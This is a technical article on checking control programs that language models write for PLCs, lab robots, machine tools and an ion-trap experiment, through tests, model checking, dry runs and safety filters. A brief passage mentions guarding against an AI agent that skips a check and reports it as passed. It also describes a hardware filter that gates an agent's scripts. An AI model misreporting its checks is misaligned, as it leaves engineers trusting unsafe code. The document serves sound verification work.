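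Another program kept a light on for a while after a motion sensor stopped detecting motion. It called its timer before passing it the sensor's current value, so the timer used the value from the previous scan. The light came on at scan 8 instead of scan 7 and was right from then on. A delay of one scan doesn't matter for a light, but with a scan of 10 milliseconds and a belt moving at 1 metre per second, the same mistake would make a pusher hit each product 10 millimetres off target.

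### Errors that disappear before anyone looks

Chen and colleagues examined 157 such failures in programs that five of the models had written directly. A reviewer sorted the failures by their main cause.

| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Outputs updated wrongly or in the wrong order | 43 |
| Arithmetic or boundary values | 35 |
| Timing or order of calls | 25 |
| Reset, or priority between commands | 15 |
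| Stored values lost or overwritten | 14 |
| Detecting the moment a signal changes | 13 |
| Starting values | 9 |
| Rounding | 3 |

A second reviewer independently sorted 40 of the programs and agreed on 33. Some programs contain several mistakes, so they could fit more than one category. Only the rounding cases might be harmless, since the benchmark requires exact equality.

The researchers then asked how many of the 157 failures a less frequent comparison would have caught. They used the same recordings and changed only which scans they compared.

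| Scans compared | Failures missed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 0 | 0% |
| Every second scan | 11 | 7% |
| Every fifth scan | 34 | 22% |
| Every tenth scan | 47 | 30% |
| Only the last scan | 98 | 62% |

Every comparison except the last-scan one also included the first and last scan of each test. The first row is zero by definition, because the 157 failures are those found by comparing every scan. The other rows depend partly on luck. For example, comparing every fifth scan misses between 19 and 44 failures, depending on where the count starts. In 144 of the 157 cases, the outputs went wrong and became right again within the same test.

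Watching a machine finish its cycle correctly is roughly the check described in the last row. A log that stores one value per second is little better if the program runs every 10 milliseconds, because it misses 99 of every 100 scans. To check a PLC program's order and timing, the engineer has to record its outputs on every scan, or at least record each output change and the scan in which it happened.

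### Several attempts and self-written tests

Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce these errors with a method called CycleGen. The model first writes a set of tests from the task description. It then writes five programs in a separate conversation, without seeing the tests. A program that fails to compile gets one repair attempt. CycleGen runs the remaining programs through the tests and keeps the one with the best result.

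The method raised the share of correct programs from 74.63% to 83.31%. Generating five programs and taking the first that had the right interface and passed the initial compilation step gave 79.94%, which is more than half of the gain. Repair and the self-written tests supplied the rest. CycleGen used more than nine times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as a single attempt. Going from five programs to eight brought no improvement.

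The strongest model, GPT-5.5, gained the least, improving by 2.3 points from 84.4% to 86.7%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next improved by 15.3 points. For the programs CycleGen delivered, the compile rate was still 11.6 points higher than the rate of correct behavior.

The tests are a weak point because the model that writes the code also writes them. In a trial with 24 tasks, Chen and colleagues ran the models' tests on the correct reference programs. Of the 138 sets of tests that ran reliably, 63 rejected the reference program on at least one counted case. Tests of this quality are useful for choosing among five candidates, where a wrong test often counts equally against all of them, but not for deciding whether a program may run on a machine. The engineer should write at least the expected outputs for the steps that could cause damage.

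### The models that nobody tested

PLCWorld tested the six models in the table above. CycleBench tested GPT-5.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5.2, Qwen3-Coder-Next, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.6-27B. Both omit several stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, which was released on September 3 (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*), shortly before the benchmarks appeared.

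Three more releases came too late for either of them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) appeared the next day. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates OpenAI's two newest models to November 17.

Newer models probably do better. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 2% of the PLCWorld cases and GPT-5.5, from 2026, completed 63%, so a figure like 24.51% on hard tasks may soon be out of date. PLCWorld also gave models one attempt and no feedback, and engineers seldom use them that way. But nobody has published results for the new models on these tasks, and a higher average wouldn't show that a particular program waits for the right sensor.

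### Writing down the evidence for each step

The check for order and timing is a table with one row for each step. The engineer can ask the model to fill it in before it writes any code, then correct it against the machine's documentation. For the gripper and the receiver, it might look like this:

| Step | May start when | Evidence that it has finished | Timeout | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
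| Close the gripper | Lift down, part present, `Holding` false | `Holding` true | 2 s | Lift stays down |
| Raise the lift | `Holding` true | Upper switch on, `Holding` still true | 4 s | Stop the lift, keep the gripper closed |
| Move to the receiver | Lift up, receiver empty and reserved | Position switch on, `Holding` still true | 6 s | Stop, keep the gripper closed |
| Lower the lift | Gripper above the receiver | Lower switch on | 4 s | Stop the lift, keep the gripper closed |
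| Open the gripper | Part resting on the receiver | `Holding` false, `X22` true | 1 s | Lift stays where it is |

The evidence has to come from a sensor. A variable that the program sets when it sends a command, such as `GripperClosed := TRUE`, shows only that the program reached that line. If no sensor reports the result, the table should show that, because a person will have to watch that step.

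A sensor reading is evidence that a step has finished only if it changed during the step. If `Holding` is stuck at true, the program in the opening example goes straight from closing to lifting. The first row prevents this by requiring `Holding` to be false before the gripper closes. The same rule would have exposed the misread `X22`, which belongs under "Evidence that it has finished" in the row for opening the gripper. Anyone entering it under "May start when" would have to explain how it could be true while the gripper still held the part.

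The timeout should be longer than the slowest movement the manufacturer permits, and shorter than the time in which a stuck movement could do damage. For a gripper that takes up to 1.2 seconds, a 2-second timeout leaves some margin. If the documentation gives no range, the engineer can time a few dozen movements, including some with a cold machine and at the lowest permitted air pressure. After a timeout, the program should go to a fault step, not the next step. The engineer should check the code for this, because a loop that ends after two seconds often falls through to the following line.

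### When two jobs want the same device

Suppose two jobs share the lift, and each part of the program sets the output for itself:

```
LiftUp := JobA_Up;
LiftUp := JobB_Up;   (* this line wins *)
```

If two jobs in a PLC program assign a value to the same output, the second assignment overrides the first every time, because the PLC sends its outputs at the end of the scan. The first job's assignment has no effect unless the second job assigns the same value, and there is no error message. A reviewer can find this fault by searching for every line that assigns a value to an output and checking that each output has exactly one.

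A variable can record which job has reserved the lift:

```
IF LiftOwner = 0 THEN
    IF JobA_Request THEN LiftOwner := 1;
    ELSIF JobB_Request THEN LiftOwner := 2;
    END_IF;
END_IF;
LiftUp := (LiftOwner = 1 AND JobA_Up)
       OR (LiftOwner = 2 AND JobB_Up);
```

If both jobs request the lift in the same scan, job A gets it first. Job A should set `LiftOwner` back to 0 only when the sensors show the lift empty and back at its starting position. If job A resets it right after its last command, job B can take over a lift that is still moving.

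This works in a PLC when both jobs run in the same program, because nothing can come between the test and the reservation. In firmware or Python, two tasks can run at once, and both may find the lift free before either has reserved it. *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (2025) treats such race conditions as one of three main threats in model-written firmware. The remedy is a lock, which only one task can hold at a time:

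```
with lift_lock:
    lift.go_to_top()
    wait_until(lift.at_top, timeout=4)
```

Python releases this lock when the block ends, even if it ends with an error, so after a timeout the next job would get a lift stuck halfway up. The program has to stop the other jobs as well, or make each job check the lift's position before using it.

Two jobs can also block each other. If job A has reserved the lift and waits for the conveyor while job B has reserved the conveyor and waits for the lift, neither will ever continue. This can't happen if every job reserves the devices in the same order, for example the lift before the conveyor. The wait for a device needs a timeout too, so that a stuck job raises a fault.

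The simplest solution is to let one job finish before the next one starts. This is slower, but it removes the kind of dependency that defines the hard tasks in PLCWorld, and the benchmark accepted such programs wherever the task's requirements allowed it. If the line can tolerate the delay, the engineer should ask for this version first and have the model add overlapping jobs only after it works.

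## Static checks and formal proof before the program runs

Suppose an engineer asks for a program that fills a tank when the operator presses Start, stops at the upper level sensor and then drains the tank until it is empty. A model might write two lines of Structured Text:

```
Fill  := (Start OR Fill) AND NOT Full;
Drain := (Full OR Drain) AND NOT Empty;
```

`Fill` and `Drain` open the two valves, and `Full` and `Empty` come from level sensors. Each valve stays open after the signal that opened it has gone. A normal cycle works correctly, but if the operator presses Start while the tank is draining, both valves are open and fresh liquid runs into the drain. Static checks can find this mistake, but the simplest ones don't.

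### Compiling

Compiling shows whether the text is a valid program for a particular controller. The compiler checks the grammar, looks up the names and compares the types, usually within seconds, and the tank program passes these checks.

The choice of compiler matters because manufacturers extend Structured Text in different ways. In *AutoPLC*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) report that only 27% of Claude 3.5's programs compiled on Siemens' TIA Portal, and 58% on CODESYS, another PLC platform. They used the vendors' compilers because the open-source ones don't support all these dialects.

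Python does little checking before a program starts. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, therefore had models write in a small robot language with its own compiler. The compiler rejects `goto 1,4` because the command also needs a heading. It also rejects any `goto` that comes before `slam`, the command that starts mapping the room. It can't check whether the robot will be able to reach a position, since someone may have moved the furniture, so a second check does this during the run.

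A wrong value in a valid program gets through. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, describe a refinery task with two setpoints, 500 for low flow and 2500 for a transmitter fault, where the fault takes priority. One model-written program amounted to this:

```
IF Fault   THEN Setpoint := 2500; END_IF;
IF LowFlow THEN Setpoint := 500;  END_IF;
```

It compiles, but when both conditions hold, the second line overwrites the first and the setpoint is 500.

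### Linting

A linter searches source code for patterns that often accompany mistakes, such as an unused variable or an output that is never set. It runs about as fast as a compiler. The unit checkers from the earlier section are specialised linters.

A linter with a rule against assigning the same output twice would flag the setpoint program. It would also flag the correct version, which has the same two lines in the opposite order, so the engineer still has to work out which order is right. A linter would report nothing in the tank program, because the program uses every variable and sets each output once.

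Tu and colleagues found that such patterns are a poor guide to how a program behaves. They checked programs for 65 tasks against a list of text features, such as required calls and constants, and compared the programs' outputs with those of a reference program. Among three older methods, the one with the best average score for text features (75.7 out of 100) had the worst for outputs (22.4). This was partly because fewer of its programs compiled, and a program that doesn't compile scores zero for its outputs.

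### Reviewing against written rules

Some mistakes are visible only to someone who knows the experiment. PCR, a method for copying DNA, normally includes a control well with no DNA, which should show no signal. If the robot uses the same tip for a DNA sample and then the control, it contaminates the control. A script with this mistake is still valid Python, and the vendor's simulator accepts it.

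*AEGIS* checks Opentrons scripts against 22 rules of this kind, for example that the robot must take a fresh tip between any DNA sample and the control. A language model receives the rules, an API reference and the script, goes through the rules one by one, and names the affected wells. It needs the API reference because the mistake may lie in a default value:

```
pipette.transfer(50, sources, targets)
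pipette.transfer(50, sources, targets, new_tip="always")
```

The first line uses the same tip for every transfer, because `new_tip` defaults to `"once"`.

The developers tested the checker on 24 scripts. They planted one mistake in each of 13 and took the other 11, which they believed to be correct, from Opentrons' tutorials and protocol library. Two of those 11, both official serial dilution tutorials, turned out to reuse tips wrongly. In a serial dilution, each well should be weaker than the one before by a fixed factor, but a used tip carries stronger liquid forward.

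The adjusted scores count these two scripts as faulty, which makes 15 faulty scripts and 9 sound ones. F1 combines missed faults and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × faults found / (2 × faults found + false alarms + faults missed)

| Checker | Faults missed (of 15) | False alarms (of 9) | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 or Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
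| Rules with GPT-4o | 0 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Rules with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4 without the rules | 0 | 3 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o without the rules | 0 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Rules as text patterns, without a model | 5 | 2 | 0.74 |

With the original labels, the flags on the two tutorials would count as false alarms, and the best score would be about 0.90. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the combined checkers run from roughly 0.88 to 1.00.

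The written rules mainly prevented false alarms. GPT-4o found every fault without them, but it also flagged eight of the nine sound scripts, and people soon stop reading warnings that are so often wrong. Text patterns alone missed five faults. Finding four of them required following the program's logic, as when a loop that relies on the default reuses a tip.

These results apply only to known rules, because each planted mistake broke one of the 22 and the developers say they didn't test unforeseen errors. If no rule covers the length of an incubation, a script with the wrong length can pass. The checker would find the fault in the tank program only if somebody had already written a rule that the two valves must never be open together. Physical faults such as a missing tip don't appear in the code, and *AEGIS* has a separate camera monitor for those.

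### Model checking

Model checking answers a narrower question with much more certainty: can any sequence of inputs make the program break a stated property? For the tank, the property is:

```
AG NOT (Fill AND Drain)
```

`AG` means "in every state the program can reach". The tank program stores two values between scans, `Fill` and `Drain`, and reads three inputs. The model checker starts with both valves closed, tries all eight combinations of the inputs, and records the resulting states. It then does the same from each new state.

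| Valves open before the scan | Valves that may be open after it |
|---|---|
| None | None, fill only, drain only |
| Fill only | None, fill only, drain only |
| Drain only | None, fill only, drain only, **both** |

Of the 24 combinations of state and input, just one breaks the property. The model checker reports it as a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that leads to the fault:

| Scan | Start | Full | Empty | Fill | Drain |
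|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE |
| 2 | TRUE | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE |

The controller starts with a full tank and opens the drain. The operator presses Start once the level has dropped below the upper sensor. A tester who always waits for the tank to empty before pressing Start would never trigger this sequence.

The repair is to add a condition to the first line:

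```
Fill  := (Start OR Fill) AND NOT Full AND NOT Drain;
Drain := (Full OR Drain) AND NOT Empty;
```

A second search again covers 24 combinations, and none of them opens both valves. Every scan begins in one of the same three states, so this proves the property for any number of scans.

The proof covers only the stated property, which a program that never opens either valve would also satisfy. The property also concerns the program's outputs, not the valves. The repaired program can turn on `Fill` one scan after it turns off `Drain`. With a 10-millisecond scan and a drain valve that takes two seconds to close, both valves are open at once for almost two seconds. To rule this out, the engineer has to add either a sensor that detects when the drain valve is closed or a delay, along with a property that refers to whichever was added.

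Larger programs are harder to verify because each stored bit doubles the number of possible states. A 16-bit counter multiplies that number by 65,536. Model checkers such as nuXmv handle many states at once, but they can still run out of time or memory.

Tu and colleagues ran 1,293 programs written by language models through PLCverif, which translates PLC code for nuXmv, and counted how often the tools could decide whether a property held. Timers made this harder than program size did.

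| Programs | Properties | Decided |
|---|---|---|
| Without timers or decimal numbers | 4,653 | 75.7% |
| With decimal numbers | 1,845 | 87.0% |
| With timers | 174 | 0% |

Most of the failures with timers came from unsupported constructs and failed translations. Only 32 of the programs contained timers, and other tools might do better. But PLC programs commonly use timers to detect a stuck gripper or a slow valve, so an engineer should find out early whether the tools can handle them. If the tools can't decide whether a safety property holds, the program may still violate it.

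### Proving that a tool misses the clamp

The model checker in the tank example examines values in the controller's memory. To rule out a collision on a machine tool, a checker also needs the positions of the clamps. *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs* (Lee, 2026) treats space as a resource that only one object can occupy at a time. Computer scientists developed separation logic to show that parts of a program don't interfere with each other's memory. Lee replaces memory addresses with small cells of the machine's workspace, each containing the tool, the workpiece material (stock), a fixture or nothing.

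The central symbol is `*`, the separating conjunction. `Tool{6} * Fixture{8,9}` means that the tool holds cell 6, the fixture holds cells 8 and 9, and the two sets have no cell in common. If the sets overlapped, the statement would be false and the proof would fail.

Lee's worked example has a single axis with cells 0 to 10. The tool starts at 0, the stock fills cells 4 to 6, and a clamp fills cells 8 and 9. A rapid move (`G00`) may enter only empty cells, while a cutting move (`G01`) may also enter stock.

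| Line | Cells entered | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `G00 X3` | 1, 2, 3 | Empty | Allowed |
| `G01 X6` | 4, 5, 6 | Stock | Allowed, and the cells become empty |
| `G00 X9` | 7, 8, 9 | Empty, then the clamp | Rejected |

In three dimensions, the method sweeps the tool's whole shape along its path. A cutting move follows a straight line. In a rapid move, the axes may not be coordinated, so the exact path is unknown and Lee requires the entire box between the start and end points to be free. This rejects some safe moves.

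The user also chooses a margin for effects such as the tool bending or lagging behind its commanded position. With a margin of one cell, `G00 X3` in the example would fail, because the enlarged tool would touch the stock in cell 4. The program would have to stop at cell 2 and cut from there.

The proof holds only if the machine matches the description on which it rests. That description has to include:

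- the position and shape of every clamp and fixture
- the size and position of the stock
- the tool's shape and length, including its holder
- the position from which the tool starts
- the margin and the size of the cells.

If an operator moves a clamp by 20 mm to fit a longer part, the proof still succeeds even though the tool will hit the clamp, because the proof uses a description of the old set-up. Someone therefore has to compare the description with the real set-up before each job.

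Even with a correct description, the proof doesn't show that the part will be right. The rules allow a cutting move anywhere in the stock, so a program that cuts through the finished surface passes. They also don't cover the spindle, so a program could push a stationary cutter into the metal and still pass.

A companion paper, *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (Lee, 2026), connects this method to a language model. The system reads fixture positions from CAD files. If a proof fails, the model receives the faulty line and the box in which the collision occurs, for example X 45 to 55, Y 45 to 55 and Z −10 to 0, with advice to raise the tool first. Lee says experimental validation is still under way, so there are no figures yet for how often the model finds a safe path or how well the method handles a full-size program.

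### Sending the results back to the model

The four PLC workflows that Kim and colleagues compared differ in which checks they use to guide the model's repairs. The earliest, *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, January 2024), had a model plan a state machine, write the Structured Text and repair it with the help of a syntax checker. The system gave the model one error at a time, because a missing semicolon can cause a series of further errors. It then passed the program to nuXmv for model checking.

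Fakih and colleagues report that their method raised the success rate from 47% to 72%. The pass rates they plot are for compilation on 40 test files, so the 72% doesn't show how many programs behaved correctly. They also ran one verified program on a small model factory.

*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compiles each program and then model-checks the code itself. If the user supplies no properties to check, the language model writes them.

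Yang and colleagues focused on the vendors' compilers. Their system, AutoPLC, gives the model examples and documentation for the platform, then has it correct faulty declarations first, since these cause many of the later error messages. On a benchmark of 914 tasks, over 90% of its programs compiled, at an average cost of $0.13 per task. On the 23 public tasks from Liu and colleagues, 78% passed formal verification.

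SemaPLC, the newest of the four, has the model review its program against a checklist, compile it, and run it on a test controller with chosen inputs. If the model changes anything, all earlier results become invalid and the checks start again. This is a good rule for people too, because fixing one fault can easily introduce another. The system also compares each claimed pass with the log, so the model can't skip a check and report it as passed.

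Tu and colleagues compared the four methods on 117 tasks with seven models. The table shows the share of tasks that passed a separate formal check.

| Method | Average of seven models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SemaPLC's agent without its PLC tools | 55.3% | 71.8% |
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 79.5% |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 82.1% |

With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC leads AutoPLC by three tasks. The researchers didn't repeat the runs to measure variation, so a difference that small may be due to chance.

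Every safety property has to hold on real equipment, but a program passed if it satisfied at least 80% of the task's properties. The tasks have about five properties each, so a program could violate one, even the one that keeps two valves from opening together, and still count as verified.

Tu and colleagues measured what each check contributed by adding the checks one at a time, using only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 65 tasks where the code had to fit into existing projects. The score for correct outputs was 23.1 out of 100 without any checks. It rose to 30.3 after they added the checklist, 43.7 after the compiler and 54.1 after the test runs. Much of the compiler's contribution came from getting programs to build. With all three checks, 24.4% of outcomes were still programs that ran but produced wrong values.

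Model checking inside the repair loop takes time. On the 117 smaller tasks, Agents4PLC typically needed 454 seconds per task, while SemaPLC, which leaves the model checker out of its loop, needed 71. Both times are short compared with how long it takes to set up a machine.

### Two checks and one misreading

Suppose that each of two checks misses 10% of faulty programs. The share that gets past both is:

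P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If the checks are independent, the share of errors that both miss is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the same model wrote both checks from the same misreading of the request, the second misses every error that the first missed, and the share stays at 10%.

Most cases probably lie in between. The table shows how many of 1,000 faulty programs would get through.

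| | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Half of each check's misses come from a shared misreading | 100 | 53 | 50 |
| All misses come from a shared misreading | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the middle row, 50 programs are based on a misreading that is also built into every check, so more checks of the same kind can't bring the number below 50.

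The gripper program that misread `X22` in Kim and colleagues' tests is a real example of such a shared misreading. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that code and model-written tests can share such errors, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

A compiler never uses the request, so it can neither repeat the model's misreading nor detect it. Using a second model to write the properties to be proved may help, but both models can misread an ambiguous sentence.

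### Who should write the properties

The properties should be written by someone who knows the equipment but hasn't read the program, such as the process engineer or the scientist who designed the experiment. They can work from the risk assessment, wiring list and manuals, and state each property in an ordinary sentence. A model can then translate the sentences into formal notation, as long as somebody checks the translation.

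People also make mistakes when they write properties. PLC engineers who audited the 117 benchmark tasks for Tu and colleagues found defects in the checks for 43 of them. The corrections covered wrong constants, contradictions and tautologies (properties that hold for every possible program).

An engineer can find many of these mistakes by running each property against a program that ought to fail. For the tank, the list might begin like this:

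| In words | Formal property | Program that must fail |
|---|---|---|
| The two valves are never open together | `AG NOT (Fill AND Drain)` | The first version of the tank program |
| The fill valve is closed when the tank is full | `AG (Full -> NOT Fill)` | The repaired version without `AND NOT Full` |
| The fill valve can open | `EF Fill` | A program that keeps both valves closed |

`EF` means "in at least one state that the program can reach", so the last property excludes a program that is safe only because it does nothing. If the model checker accepts a program from the right-hand column, the property is wrong and earlier passes on it can't be relied on.

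## Dry runs of the exact program

A program can command values that don't appear anywhere in its text. Take a loop that lowers a robot arm:

```
for i in range(1, 9):
    arm.move_down(i)   # millimetres
```

Each step is at most 8 mm long, but together the steps lower the arm by 36 mm. A dry run reveals this total because it executes the program and records every position.

The first dry run should be done with the hardware disconnected, so it can't break anything. The second uses the real machine, but with no material, no tool or reduced power.

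### With the hardware disconnected

In a disconnected run, a software stand-in replaces each driver. It accepts the same commands but only records them:

```
class StandInHeater:
    def set_target(self, celsius):
        log.append((clock.now(), "heater", "target", celsius))
```

Some laboratory software already supports dry runs. *PyLabRobot*, an open-source library for pipetting robots, comes with a simulated robot, so a script can run without any equipment. In tests of *AutoLabs*, a system in which language models plan chemistry experiments, five experiments ran in a mode where the robot's arms don't move, and two of them then ran for real.

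A few more lines compare the trace with a list of limits:

```
LIMITS = {("heater", "target"): (20, 70)}

for time, device, setting, value in log:
    low, high = LIMITS[device, setting]
    if not low <= value <= high:
        raise ValueError(f"{device} {setting} = {value}")
```

If the program uses a device that isn't on the list, the lookup fails and the check stops with an error. This is the right default because nobody has decided what that device may do.

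Limits on settings catch 600 degrees where 60 was intended, but they miss a permitted value in the wrong place. To find such errors, *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) compares traces of generated programs with traces of reference programs. Each trace lists every change to a setting, with the setting's name, its new value and the time, and the tool lines up the two lists. The programs were for a beamline, a measuring station that uses intense X-rays.

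One task was to measure a sample on a grid, with x from 0 to 0.3 mm in steps of 0.15 and y from 0 to 0.6 mm in steps of 0.2. The model Athene-v2 wrote a program that amounts to this:

```
for x in (0, 0.15, 0.3):
    for y in (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6):
        sam.xr(x)
        sam.yr(y)
        sam.measure(1)
```

All the numbers are right, but `xr` and `yr` move the sample *by* a distance, and the task needs `xabs` and `yabs`, which move it *to* a position. If the sample starts at zero, it ends up here:

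| Measurement | Intended position (mm) | Actual position (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) |
| 3 | (0, 0.4) | (0, 0.6) |
| 4 | (0, 0.6) | (0, 1.2) |
| 5 | (0.15, 0) | (0.15, 1.2) |
| 12 | (0.3, 0.6) | (1.8, 3.6) |

The first two measurements are in the right place, so anyone who reads only the top of the trace will miss the mistake.

A mismatch with the reference is a reason to read that part of the trace, but it doesn't prove that the program is wrong. For the same task, GPT-5 wrote a program that scans back and forth to save travel. It measures the same 12 points when it starts at zero, but its trace matched the reference by only 60%, compared with 47% for the faulty program. Two beamline scientists wrote code for the 20 more complex tasks, and only 55% and 40% of their programs passed the strictest comparison.

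A trace can also look complete before the equipment is ready. *Representation Handoffs for OpenArm-Based Laboratory Mobile Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot whose dry run produced a full trace even though its camera positions were still placeholders and nobody had measured the table's height.

### Checking every operation in an ion trap

The most detailed example of such a check comes from a physics laboratory at Duke University. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, from June 2026, describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 that writes programs for experiments on trapped ions, charged atoms or molecules that electric fields hold in place. The programs run on ARTIQ, a control system that switches lasers and voltages with nanosecond precision. Before a script reaches the hardware, it goes through a filter:

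1. A text check rejects certain patterns, such as commands to the host computer's operating system.
2. The script runs on a separate computer against software stand-ins, which gives a line-by-line trace of its hardware operations.
3. The filter compares each frequency, amplitude, phase, voltage and pulse with limits that the operator has set for that particular device.
4. A value outside its limits blocks the script. A device or command without limits also blocks it, and a person then has to decide.
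5. If everything is within limits, the filter issues a single-use approval for that exact script.

Riesebos and Brown (2022), in *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software*, describe a simulator that replaces device drivers with stand-ins. Every ARTIQ project has a central file that lists its devices and their drivers. The simulator changes the drivers in that list when the experiment starts, so nobody has to change the experiment's code. Each stand-in stores a value with its scheduled time, so a tester can look up, for example, the frequency of a signal at any moment. Programs ran 6.9 times faster on average in the simulator than on the real hardware.

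The filter approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a test set. If those scripts are typical, the true rate of false rejections is probably below 0.5%. The filter also rejected every commanded value beyond a set limit, including values in the hardware's own units and values that built up over a loop. It doesn't use a language model to decide, so a wrong explanation from the agent can't influence the decision.

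The paper is inconsistent about undeclared devices. According to its description of the design, they are blocked, as in step 4, but according to its list of limitations, channels that the operator never declared pass the check. Anyone who copies the design should test it with a script that uses an undeclared device.

A more basic limitation concerns sensors. The stand-in for the photon counter always returns zero. Suppose a script contains these lines, and the laser's limit is 0.5:

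```
if counter.read() > 20:
    laser.set_power(0.9)
else:
    laser.set_power(0.2)
```

The trace contains only the 0.2, which is within the limit, but on the real hardware the script can command 0.9. The text check rejects simple branches like this one but can miss a branch where the reading first passes through other variables. The researchers therefore vouch only for scripts whose hardware operations don't depend on measurements. That covers their calibrations, which follow a fixed sequence, but not a gripper program that reacts to a sensor at every step.

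Trying every combination of readings soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no readings give 1,024 paths, and a loop that runs until a reading changes has no fixed number. A tester can still try a few important readings with Riesebos and Brown's simulator, which lets them set what each input returns and when. For each sensor that affects a decision, it makes sense to try a normal value, a value on each side of the threshold, a stuck value and no reply. Testing how readings change in response to the program's own commands requires a model of the equipment.

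A dry run can also miss some timing errors. ARTIQ programs schedule operations slightly ahead of time, and the hardware raises an error if the processor falls behind and schedules one in the past. The simulator only estimates the hardware's clock, so a program can pass the dry run and still fail this way on the real system.

The filter also doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense, so a script can stay within every limit and still run a meaningless sequence. The operator also has to set limits on combinations of channels. If three channels feed the same beam and each supplies 40% of the power the beam may carry, the total is 120%. The trace contains only what this script commands, so it doesn't show a laser that an earlier script left on.

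### Comparing a toolpath with the intended shape

For machine tools, the trace is a path, and software can compare it with the path the user wanted. *GLLM* (Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert, 2025) includes this check in a system that turns written descriptions into G-code. A language model first extracts the intended path from the description, and the user checks a drawing of it. The system then writes the G-code, extracts the path from its X and Y coordinates, and calculates the Hausdorff distance between that path and the intended one.

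To find this distance, the software takes each point on one path and measures how far it is from the nearest point on the other. It does this in both directions and keeps the largest result:

H(A, B) = max( max over a in A of d(a, B), max over b in B of d(b, A) )

Here d(a, B) is the distance from point a to the nearest point of B. Suppose the user wants a square with sides of 40 mm, and the program gets one corner wrong:

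| Intended corner | Nearest corner in the program | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 mm |
| (40, 0) | (40, 0) | 0 mm |
| (40, 40) | (40, 43) | 3 mm |
| (0, 40) | (0, 40) | 0 mm |

The other direction gives the same four distances, so the Hausdorff distance is 3 mm. With a tolerance of 0.5 mm, the program fails, and the model receives the distance and tries again. Measuring in both directions matters when a point is missing. If the program left out the corner at (40, 40), its three remaining corners would each match an intended one exactly, but the missing corner would be 40 mm from the nearest corner in the program.

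The distance ignores the order of the points. If the program visits the right corners in the wrong order, such as (0, 0), (40, 40), (40, 0), (0, 40), comparing only the corners gives zero, although the tool cuts diagonally across the part. Adding points along each line exposes this mistake, because the centre of the square is 20 mm from the nearest edge, but a path that runs backwards still gives zero.

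GLLM's comparison also leaves out height. A cut 20 mm deep instead of 2 mm gives the same X and Y coordinates, so depth needs a separate check. *Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (He, Nandi and Pai, 2025) describes a tool that compares 3D-printing programs in all three dimensions. The tool represents each printing move as a box of plastic, as wide as the nozzle and as high as the layer, and shows where the boxes from two programs differ.

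Abdelaal and colleagues tested GLLM on six shapes. When the system first organised the request into a fixed list of parameters, its success rate was 100% for most of the shapes. But success meant passing the system's own checks, which relied on an intended path generated by a language model. If the model misreads the description and the user approves the drawing without noticing, a program for the wrong shape can pass.

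### With the hardware connected

A clean trace does not show whether the machine is set up as the program assumes. The operator can then check the setup by running the same file on the real equipment with the dangerous or expensive part removed.

| Method | What to look for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Water instead of reagents | Wrong wells or volumes, missed tip changes, drips | Thick or foaming liquids, the chemistry itself |
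| Cutting air above the workpiece | Wrong zero point, swapped axes, sudden plunges | Cutting forces, vibration |
| Reduced speed | Collisions, stretched cables, places that could trap a hand | Overshoot, swinging loads |
| Single steps | A next move that differs from the expected one | Errors in timing between steps |
| Motor power or compressed air off | Outputs that switch in the wrong order | Whether anything would have moved correctly |

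Food colouring makes errors easier to see in a dry run with water. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) had a pipetting robot fill plates with coloured patterns, such as a diagonal and a rainbow checkerboard, from descriptions in ordinary language. A wrong well in such a pattern is obvious. Colour also helped the camera monitor in *AEGIS*, which caught three of five incomplete dispenses with red dye and three of five with yellow, but none of five with plain water.

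To cut air, the operator raises the zero point by a fixed amount, say 50 mm, and watches the tool pass over the clamps. The real run will be 50 mm lower, so a tool that clears a clamp by only 30 mm in the dry run will then run 20 mm into the clamp. The operator should set the offset on the machine, not in the file, so that the program tested is the same one that will cut the part.

At 10% of its normal speed, an arm has 1% of its normal kinetic energy, so a collision does far less damage. But slow movements can trigger timeouts that full-speed movements would not. A movement that normally takes 1 second takes about 10, so a 4-second timeout stops the program. Operators should not lengthen the timeout just to get through the dry run.

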